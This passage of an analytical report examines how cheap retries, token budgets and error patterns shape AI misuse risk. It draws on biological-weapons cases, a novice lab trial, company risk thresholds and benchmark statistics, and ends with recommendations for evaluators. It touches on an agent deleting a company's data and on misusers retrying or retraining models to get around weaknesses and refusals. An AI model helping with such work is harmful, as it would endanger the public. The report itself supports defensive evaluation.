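Separate backups reduce this advantage because the attacker has to destroy them too, which is why the FortiGate attacker's interest in backup servers was ominous. These backups protect against both careless and hostile agents, although a hostile operator will look for the copies and may wait for a delay to expire.

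The person who gives an agent too much access often suffers when it causes an accident, and so has a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when others share the loss. The rental companies that depended on PocketOS had no say in which token was on its developer's machine.

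## Biological weapons work, where each retry is slow and costly

Someone misusing an AI agent to write an exploit can keep trying after a thousand failures, because each attempt takes little time and a script can check the result. Most of the work of making a biological weapon takes place in a laboratory, with living material that takes time to grow. An AI agent can help plan that work, but a person usually has to carry it out.

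### What a retry costs in a laboratory

A single attempt can take weeks, and a failed one uses up materials that then need replacing. A mistake with a dangerous pathogen can infect the person handling it. Purchases also leave records, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism. Using commercial AI models leaves records too. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).

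Experimental results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

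Building a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, an attempt succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, as Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. The 50 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how much the time per attempt matters. At those odds, an attacker needs 128 attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt takes six weeks, they can make 17 in two years, which gives them a 12 percent chance of at least one success. An exploit-writing agent with the same odds and one-hour attempts could make more than 17,000 in that time and would almost certainly succeed.

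If the attacker could always tell which step had failed and repeat only that one, the seven steps would take 14 tries on average. Ambiguous results make this difficult. If the attacker notices half of the failures and any missed failure ruins the run, the sequence succeeds 6 percent of the time. Noticing 80 percent of failures raises this to 28 percent. Without any checking, raising each step's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent gives the whole sequence a 3 percent chance. An AI model that helped people recognise failures could therefore matter more than one that made each step somewhat more likely to work.

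An accident or a suspicious supplier can also end the project for good. If each run carries a 5 percent risk of that, the formula for intruders on a monitored network puts the attacker's chance of ever succeeding at no more than about 14 percent, no matter how many runs they attempt. This limit applies only if someone notices the project.

### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) describe the cult's efforts and difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

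In 1990, after a humiliating defeat in a parliamentary election, the cult sprayed large amounts of what it hoped was a biological weapon from trucks. Its targets included Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical weapons facilities.

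The cult started again in 1992 with a different pathogen. When members released their product from the roof of a building in a residential area, the neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Further releases also harmed nobody, as far as is known. In 1993 the cult went back to its first method and failed again in attacks on individuals and a subway station.

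Aum had been working on chemical weapons at the same time, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. It killed and injured people with the nerve agent sarin in several attacks, including the one on the subway. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of the study's first edition that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for chemical weapons.

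The cult had millions of dollars, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, though he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the programme most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either pathogen. If so, the failures were not bad luck, and spraying more of the product could not have helped. He also thinks several later obstacles would each probably have stopped the cult anyway. Members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy, but an effective weapon would almost certainly have harmed them too.

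None of these failures ended the programme, because nobody outside the cult recognised them as attacks. Bleek writes that the lack of consequences emboldened the group. A failed attempt can be expensive without ending a programme. The 1990 arrests interrupted the biological work more than any of the failed attacks did, although the police were investigating something else. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the threat of detection alone can make a secret programme stop, move its equipment or destroy part of its stock.

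Aum is a single, very odd case, and the interviews took place years after the events. But it shows that a group that fails at one kind of attack can still be dangerous. The cult's weakness in biology protected its targets from biological weapons, but it then turned to chemical weapons, which it was able to use.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outperforming specialists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much this would help a beginner in a real laboratory, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

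The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

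The participants were beginners with 156 hours of laboratory time, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Even so, only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered anyone. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent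 of the others.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the non-profit that ran the trial, claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The trial is poor evidence against a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few finished that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

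Hong and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had a four-hour introduction to using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But the trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. Even the nine who finished had therefore not shown that they could manage such a project alone.

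The trial's most important limit is the age of its models. Joe Torres, one of its authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much those answers had mattered. Its researchers came from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

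One of the core tasks began with choosing materials from a list, which a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. The trial's own count had made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones.

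If the other 31 had made the right choices and then done equally well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Newer models had therefore removed part of the protection that the trial measured within about a year, although the hands-on part of the task had not changed.

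### Counting the fatal errors in a plan

AI companies can't let people build weapons to test their models, so they have people write plans. Graders score the plans and count critical failures, errors serious enough to make a plan fail. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety documentation, reports one such trial in virology. Plans written with help from Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Opus 4.6. The average score was 0.27 out of 1 in the control group and as high as 0.68 with Mythos Preview.

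One critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, but an average of 4.3 is less reassuring than it seems because, like an average success rate, it does not distinguish random slips from systematic deficits. If a model makes the same four errors in every draft, a hundred new drafts will all contain those errors. If there are instead 40 possible errors, and each appears independently in one draft out of ten, the average is still four, but about one draft in 68 contains no errors.

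Producing 68 drafts costs very little, but a novice cannot tell which one is sound, and testing each in a laboratory would take weeks. Random errors therefore protect against harm better here than in exploit writing.

An expert reader makes a large difference in both cases. If the reader catches each error 80 percent of the time, 45 percent of drafts end up free of errors when the errors are random, and 41 percent when every draft contains the same four. As with break-ins, a deficit protects only against people who cannot supply what is missing. An expert who can find these errors already has much of the necessary knowledge, so the model may mainly save them time.

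An average error count doesn't show how often the same error recurs across drafts, which would be useful to know. Other tests suggest that some weaknesses are systematic. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the failures could still be random. If they are not, the agents lack judgment about what matters, which a knowledgeable person can supply in a sentence.

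OpenAI mainly compares its models' scores on a set of tests with thresholds. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it takes the answer that a model gives most often in 32 attempts, which removes some random errors. Refusals lower a model's score, so OpenAI also counts them as correct answers to estimate the underlying ability. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released in October 2026 to approved organisations only, uses the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Rosalind scored 78 percent on the test and Astra 63 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Rosalind refused 9 percent of the questions and Astra 29 percent. With refusals counted as correct, Rosalind's score is 85 percent, above the 80 percent that indicates high capability. OpenAI rates Rosalind's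 biological and chemical risk as High, one level below Critical, and warns that the tests do not fully measure the ability to cause harm.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 and not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June it had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

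Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Weaknesses that persist in a new model are unlikely to be random errors, although these two models were released close together and differed only modestly on Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, followed in November. People had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The best report came from a team of experts on viruses that infect bacteria. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment",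 such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

This is some evidence against the idea that an expert reader would simply remove the errors, since the best team had expertise and its plan was still not feasible. But 16 hours is very little time to correct a plan, and a state programme could take years. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that Anthropic's method will show in advance when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that the company changed its threshold for new weapons during the year, which makes judgments before and after the change harder to compare.

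For the threshold on known weapons, Anthropic no longer relies on the model being incapable and adds safeguards instead. For the threshold on new weapons, it still relies partly on the model's poor judgment. But making a known weapon takes more than a model's help with planning, and how much protection remains depends on how hard the laboratory work is.

### Whether hands-on skill will remain a barrier

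Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main obstacle to biological weapons is tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that people find hard to put into words, and that AI does little to remove it. In one of her examples, the designers of a Soviet weapon sent full instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant still needed five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three years of experiments. The staff at such a plant were not novices, so a chatbot's instructions are unlikely to be enough for a beginner.

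She also argues that people without the relevant knowledge can't recognise errors in a model's advice, as happened to many participants in the Hong trial. A weapon also requires more than a pathogen. Each stage from production to release needs different expertise, and secrecy makes it harder for a group to learn.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A person can learn the basic manual techniques in days under supervision, or in weeks alone. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, which students and amateurs routinely learn.

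The two sides largely agree that expert judgment takes years to acquire, but disagree about whether an attack requires it. The evidence does not settle this, because the cases concern different kinds of attempts. Staff at the Soviet plant were trying to produce a weapon, a much larger undertaking than growing a pathogen. Aum failed despite years of effort, but Bleek blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. In the Hong trial, more than half of the people without AI learned within eight weeks to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected, but fewer than 7 percent completed all three core tasks. That fits the view that single skills are easy to acquire but hard to combine.

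Students also learn these skills through hands-on mentoring, as Olvera stresses in *Tacit Knowledge*. AI could partly replace the mentor. Belfer Center researchers at Harvard think language models can already help users troubleshoot and can substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, while novices with AI averaged 28 percent and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The novices scored far below the models they were using, so they did not benefit from much of the models' ability. Better models may narrow that gap by asking the right questions themselves, but a written test doesn't measure what a person has to see or feel.

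Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors should weaken as models make fewer of them, and the reanalysis of the trial suggests this is already happening. Her point about practice is more durable. According to a University of Cambridge analysis of AI and biological threats, nobody can avoid repeated testing in the real world, and the move from design to the physical world is a significant pinch point. Correct advice reduces the number of failed experiments, but each experiment still takes as long.

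A person without laboratory skills could also pay someone else to do the work. In March 2026 the American company Ginkgo Bioworks launched a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for running it in its automated laboratory, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Such services are at an early stage. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, only 1 percent said that AI was delivering value in the laboratory itself. OpenAI has begun to monitor this route, and its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

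A customer of an automated laboratory needs less skill but has to show the order to a company that can refuse it, record it or call the police. If the companies check their orders, automation could therefore replace the skill barrier with a risk of detection. The police who visited Aum's neighbours in 1993 had samples of the cult's product but did not test them for about two years.

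## Telling random slips from missing abilities by running tests many times

The virology trial's average error counts could not separate random errors from recurring ones. When a computer can score a task, testers can tell the two apart by giving an agent the same task many times.

### Reach and reliability

Suppose that a share $q$ of the tasks in a test is within an agent's reach, and that each attempt at one of those tasks succeeds with chance $r$. The agent never solves the rest. After $k$ attempts at every task, the share that it has solved at least once is, on average,

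$$q\,[1-(1-r)^k].$$

More attempts raise this share towards $q$ but never above it. The erratic and patchy agents described earlier are the two extremes. With a third agent between them, all three score 30 percent on a single attempt:

| Agent | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic ($q$ = 100%, $r$ = 30%) | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |
| In between ($q$ = 60%, $r$ = 50%) | 30% | 45% | 58% | 60% |
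| Patchy ($q$ = 30%, $r$ = 100%) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A curve that flattens early therefore points to a systematic deficit.

Two runs of each task are enough for a first estimate of $q$ and $r$. If the agent solves a share $A$ of the tasks on one run and a share $B$ on both runs, then $A=qr$ and $B=qr^2$, so $r=B/A$ and $q=A^2/B$. An agent that solves 30 percent of the tasks on one run and 15 percent on both has a reach $q$ of 60 percent. If it instead solves 27 percent on both, its reach is 33 percent.

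Real tasks do not fall into two groups, which makes the estimate of $q$ too low. Suppose that an agent solves a fifth of the tasks nine times in ten, another two fifths one time in twenty, and the rest never. It solves 20 percent of the tasks on one run and about 16 percent on both of two runs, which gives an estimate of 25 percent for $q$. But ten attempts would solve 36 percent of the tasks, and a hundred would solve 60 percent. Apart from chance variation, the error always goes in this direction, so an estimate from two runs makes an agent look safer than it is.

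For misuse, the relevant measure is how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents never got any task right on all three attempts. This doesn't show that they lacked the ability, since an agent with a 30 percent chance on each attempt would succeed three times in a row less than 3 percent of the time. For each task of another type, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on either all three attempts or none, so retrying gained it nothing.

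### How many failures show that an ability is missing

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. An agent that can solve a task one time in ten still has a 43 percent chance of failing it eight times in a row, so eight failures are weak evidence that the agent can't solve a given task. In eight further runs, modified versions of the agent solved seven of the 83. If the agent could have solved each of them one time in ten, they should have solved about 47. Most of the 83 must therefore be tasks that the agent would solve much less than one time in ten, or never.

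For a single task, if all $n$ attempts fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per attempt is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$. A misuser who makes $k$ attempts then succeeds with a chance of at most

$$1-0.05^{k/n}.$$

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest chance per attempt that remains plausible | Highest chance for a misuser who tries 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
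| 16 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may be zero. But to show with this confidence that a misuser has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding, testers need to see about 28 failures in a row for each attempt the misuser will make. Few tests include nearly that many runs, so most claims that an agent cannot do something also rest on other evidence, such as how it failed.

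### Large budgets and repeated answers

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at UK AISI. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of work on a command line;
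- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software;
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems;
- HealthBench, a set of medical questions; and
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

The researchers reused UK AISI's earlier results for the other two benchmarks, which both test hacking. One is a set of 71 short exercises, and the other is a long simulated attack on a network.

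Each model ran each task five times under each of two sets of rules. Under one set, the model received only confirmation that its answer was saved, while under the other it was told whether the answer was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In the main experiment, a run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times as many as benchmarks typically allow.

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, and define reliability as the share of runs that succeed on those tasks. These measures correspond roughly to $q$ and $r$. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks where the researchers could measure it, and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. Reach grew most on FrontierMath and the short hacking exercises. Newer models are therefore missing fewer abilities and also slip less often.

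Requiring two successes before counting a task as within a model's reach rules out single lucky results, but some misusers need only one success. A task that the model solves one time in ten has only an 8 percent chance of meeting this requirement in five runs, and a 26 percent chance in ten.

Repeated answers within a run helped on every benchmark in the main experiment. The researchers also asked whether ten shorter runs do better than one long run if both use the same number of tokens in total:

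| Benchmark | Success after repeated answers, relative to the first answer | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.71 times | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 1.40 times | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.27 times | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 1.19 times | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 1.11 times | 62.5% | 65.3% |

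Splitting the budget across several short runs helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a fresh attempt needs few tokens. It helped little on the other three, where a model uses tools in an environment that keeps its earlier work, and a short run may end before the model has made much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

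An agent in a long run can try something, test it and try something else, so the run already contains many retries. A small gain from repeating the whole run therefore doesn't show that the remaining failures are systematic.

Someone still has to recognise the right answer. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in those runs, success fell on most benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Telling the model whether it was right raised the gain from repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam from 9 to 25 percentage points.

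### When the test causes the plateau

A flat curve shows that more attempts under the same conditions would not help much, but it doesn't show that the models have reached the limit of their ability. On HealthBench, raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, but ten separate runs solved far more of the same questions than one run with the same total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, tokens beyond the usual limit added just as little, while repeated answers raised success by about a quarter.

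UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports similar problems in tests of hacking. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released in November 2025 and older ones, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 rounds of interaction per attempt. Both groups did better with larger budgets, but the older models gained less. They tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in such tests.

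Models solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who set the limit at 10 million could have mistaken failures on those tasks for a missing ability. A misuser can remove such a limit by paying more, and attempts with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

The software around the model also affects performance. UK AISI's agents used a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of more of it. UK AISI says it cannot measure precisely how much of the gain came from such software rather than the models. An older model that levelled off might do better with better software, which a misuser could write or download.

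A fixed limit on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person needs. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens and a week takes billions, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. At the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon for 80 percent success on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

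A misuser can sometimes gain more from fresh attempts than from more tokens in one run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents' solutions using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The best of ten independent attempts beats an eleventh ten times out of eleven, so spending ten times as much on fresh attempts adds 400 points. Four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. But at the largest budgets, with the results from all four benchmarks combined, each system gained less than 400 points from a tenfold increase, so starting again would have been better by then.

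How an agent fails can help testers tell whether the set-up or the model limited it. In the tests of the small coding agent, 93 percent of the unsuccessful runs on one machine ended with an answer that the test rejected and only 0.4 percent ran out of time, so more time would probably have changed little. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about 39 percent of the runs that failed despite feedback had used up their tokens, and some of those might have succeeded with more.

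### Failure rates over a long task

Before testers had many repeated runs, researchers tried to learn how agents fail from the way success falls as tasks get longer. The simplest explanation is the constant failure rate in Forethought's 2025 essay, which Toby Ord wrote. If $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent's success rate falls with task length like radioactive decay, with a half-life $h$ equal to the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as $h$, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord thought the decay pattern suggested that a long task is a series of smaller ones, that failing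 any of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

He changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible model to METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that the failure rate probably falls over the course of a task. Hamilton's model adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ (kappa), so that the chance of success becomes

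$$2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. For people the estimate was about 0.37. An agent and a person with the same 50 percent horizon would then differ on both shorter and longer tasks:

| Task length | Constant rate ($\kappa$ = 1) | Typical AI model ($\kappa$ = 0.6) | People ($\kappa$ = 0.37) |
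|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 times the horizon | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

This is bad for employers, because an agent with a forty-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes under the constant rate. Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long.

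Under the new model, retries also seem much more effective. A task ten times as long as the horizon would take a thousand attempts on average at a constant failure rate, but only about 16 if $\kappa$ is 0.6. The figure of 16 assumes that every task of that length has a 6 percent chance of success on each attempt. An agent that always solves the same 6 percent of tasks and always fails the rest would gain nothing from retrying.

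An agent's hourly failure rate can seem to fall as tasks get longer when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent fails 28 percent of one-hour tasks. Between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, its success rate drops by only about 7 percent, from 25 percent to a little over 23, because almost all of its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall from 28 to 7 percent, although it is constant within each task.

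Ord pointed out in the 2025 essay that a mixture of people with different abilities could produce the same effect in the human data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if METR's curve is shallow enough, it can come from tasks whose failure rates stay constant, fall or rise as the agent works. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which of these is happening.

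If every task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task that is equally hard per hour, because either way it has to work for two hours without failing. This also holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's data. For the five frontier models in METR's first release, two runs both succeeded more often than constant or falling failure rates would allow. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

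Runs can also agree too often because they share a fault, for instance when testers launched them together on the same machines, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. Even so, the result could mean either that agents fail more as a task goes on or that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. Zhao says settling this will take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

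For a misuser, the cause of a failure matters less than how often runs agree. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is $2A-B$, where $A$ is the success rate of a single run and $B$ is the rate at which both runs succeed. If $A$ is 50 percent, a second run raises success to 75 percent when $B$ is 25 percent, but only to 60 percent when $B$ is 40 percent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent they would have expected if the runs were independent. Retries on METR's tasks therefore add less than the average success rates suggest, as the results for GPT-5 also indicated.

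### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers rather than success rates. It divides a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. It measures incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0.

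Researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter runs at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

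Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced models will fail at complex tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures can still harm a company whose agents can delete data, and they may help someone misusing a model. Inconsistent errors tend to cancel out, so a user who cannot check any single answer can ask many times and combine the results. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually cannot undo its actions.

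But retries may never succeed even when an agent's errors are inconsistent. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's automatic checks each attempt passed. Suppose a task has two checks, and half of an agent's attempts pass only the first while the other half pass only the second. Half of the error counts as variance, yet no attempt passes both checks. If another agent passes each check independently half of the time, its incoherence score is the same, but a quarter of its attempts pass both checks, and it has a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Testers assessing misuse risk therefore need to count complete successes as well. The models in the study date from 2025, so the exact shares may no longer apply.

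### What evaluators should report for misuse

An average score suits an employer who will run an agent once on each job. For a misuser who can retry cheaply and check the results, evaluators should report the share of tasks solved in at least one of many runs, along with the number of runs and the token budget for each. Published results often omit these details. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including companies' safety documentation and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task.

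Evaluators should also test at several token budgets, because success at a single budget doesn't show whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. If it was, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. UK AISI now evaluates frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. Evaluators should try both long runs and many short ones, since a misuser can choose whichever works better.

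When no run succeeds, evaluators should report how large a chance of success the test can rule out. Seeing 28 failures for each of a misuser's 100 attempts would take 2,800 runs, which would cost about $28,000 for one task at UK AISI's average of $10 a run. That is affordable for a few tasks whose success would be especially dangerous, but not for a whole benchmark.

Counting only the best of many runs requires accurate scoring, because each extra run is another chance to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues used an AI model to mark answers to Humanity's Last Exam. It wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers, judged against two stronger models. Even at that error rate, 100 attempts at each question could produce a false success on up to 5 percent of questions.

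A misuser can also switch models or retrain one. According to UK AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, so an older model may succeed where the latest one fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that the success rate over many attempts does not limit what a model could do after further training. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so a plateau in its success rate gives less assurance.

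For attacks on monitored networks, the best of a hundred runs can overstate the danger, because an alarm during the first run might have ended the attack. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the agent did something that would have got it caught.

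## Simulated network attacks and sudden gains in success

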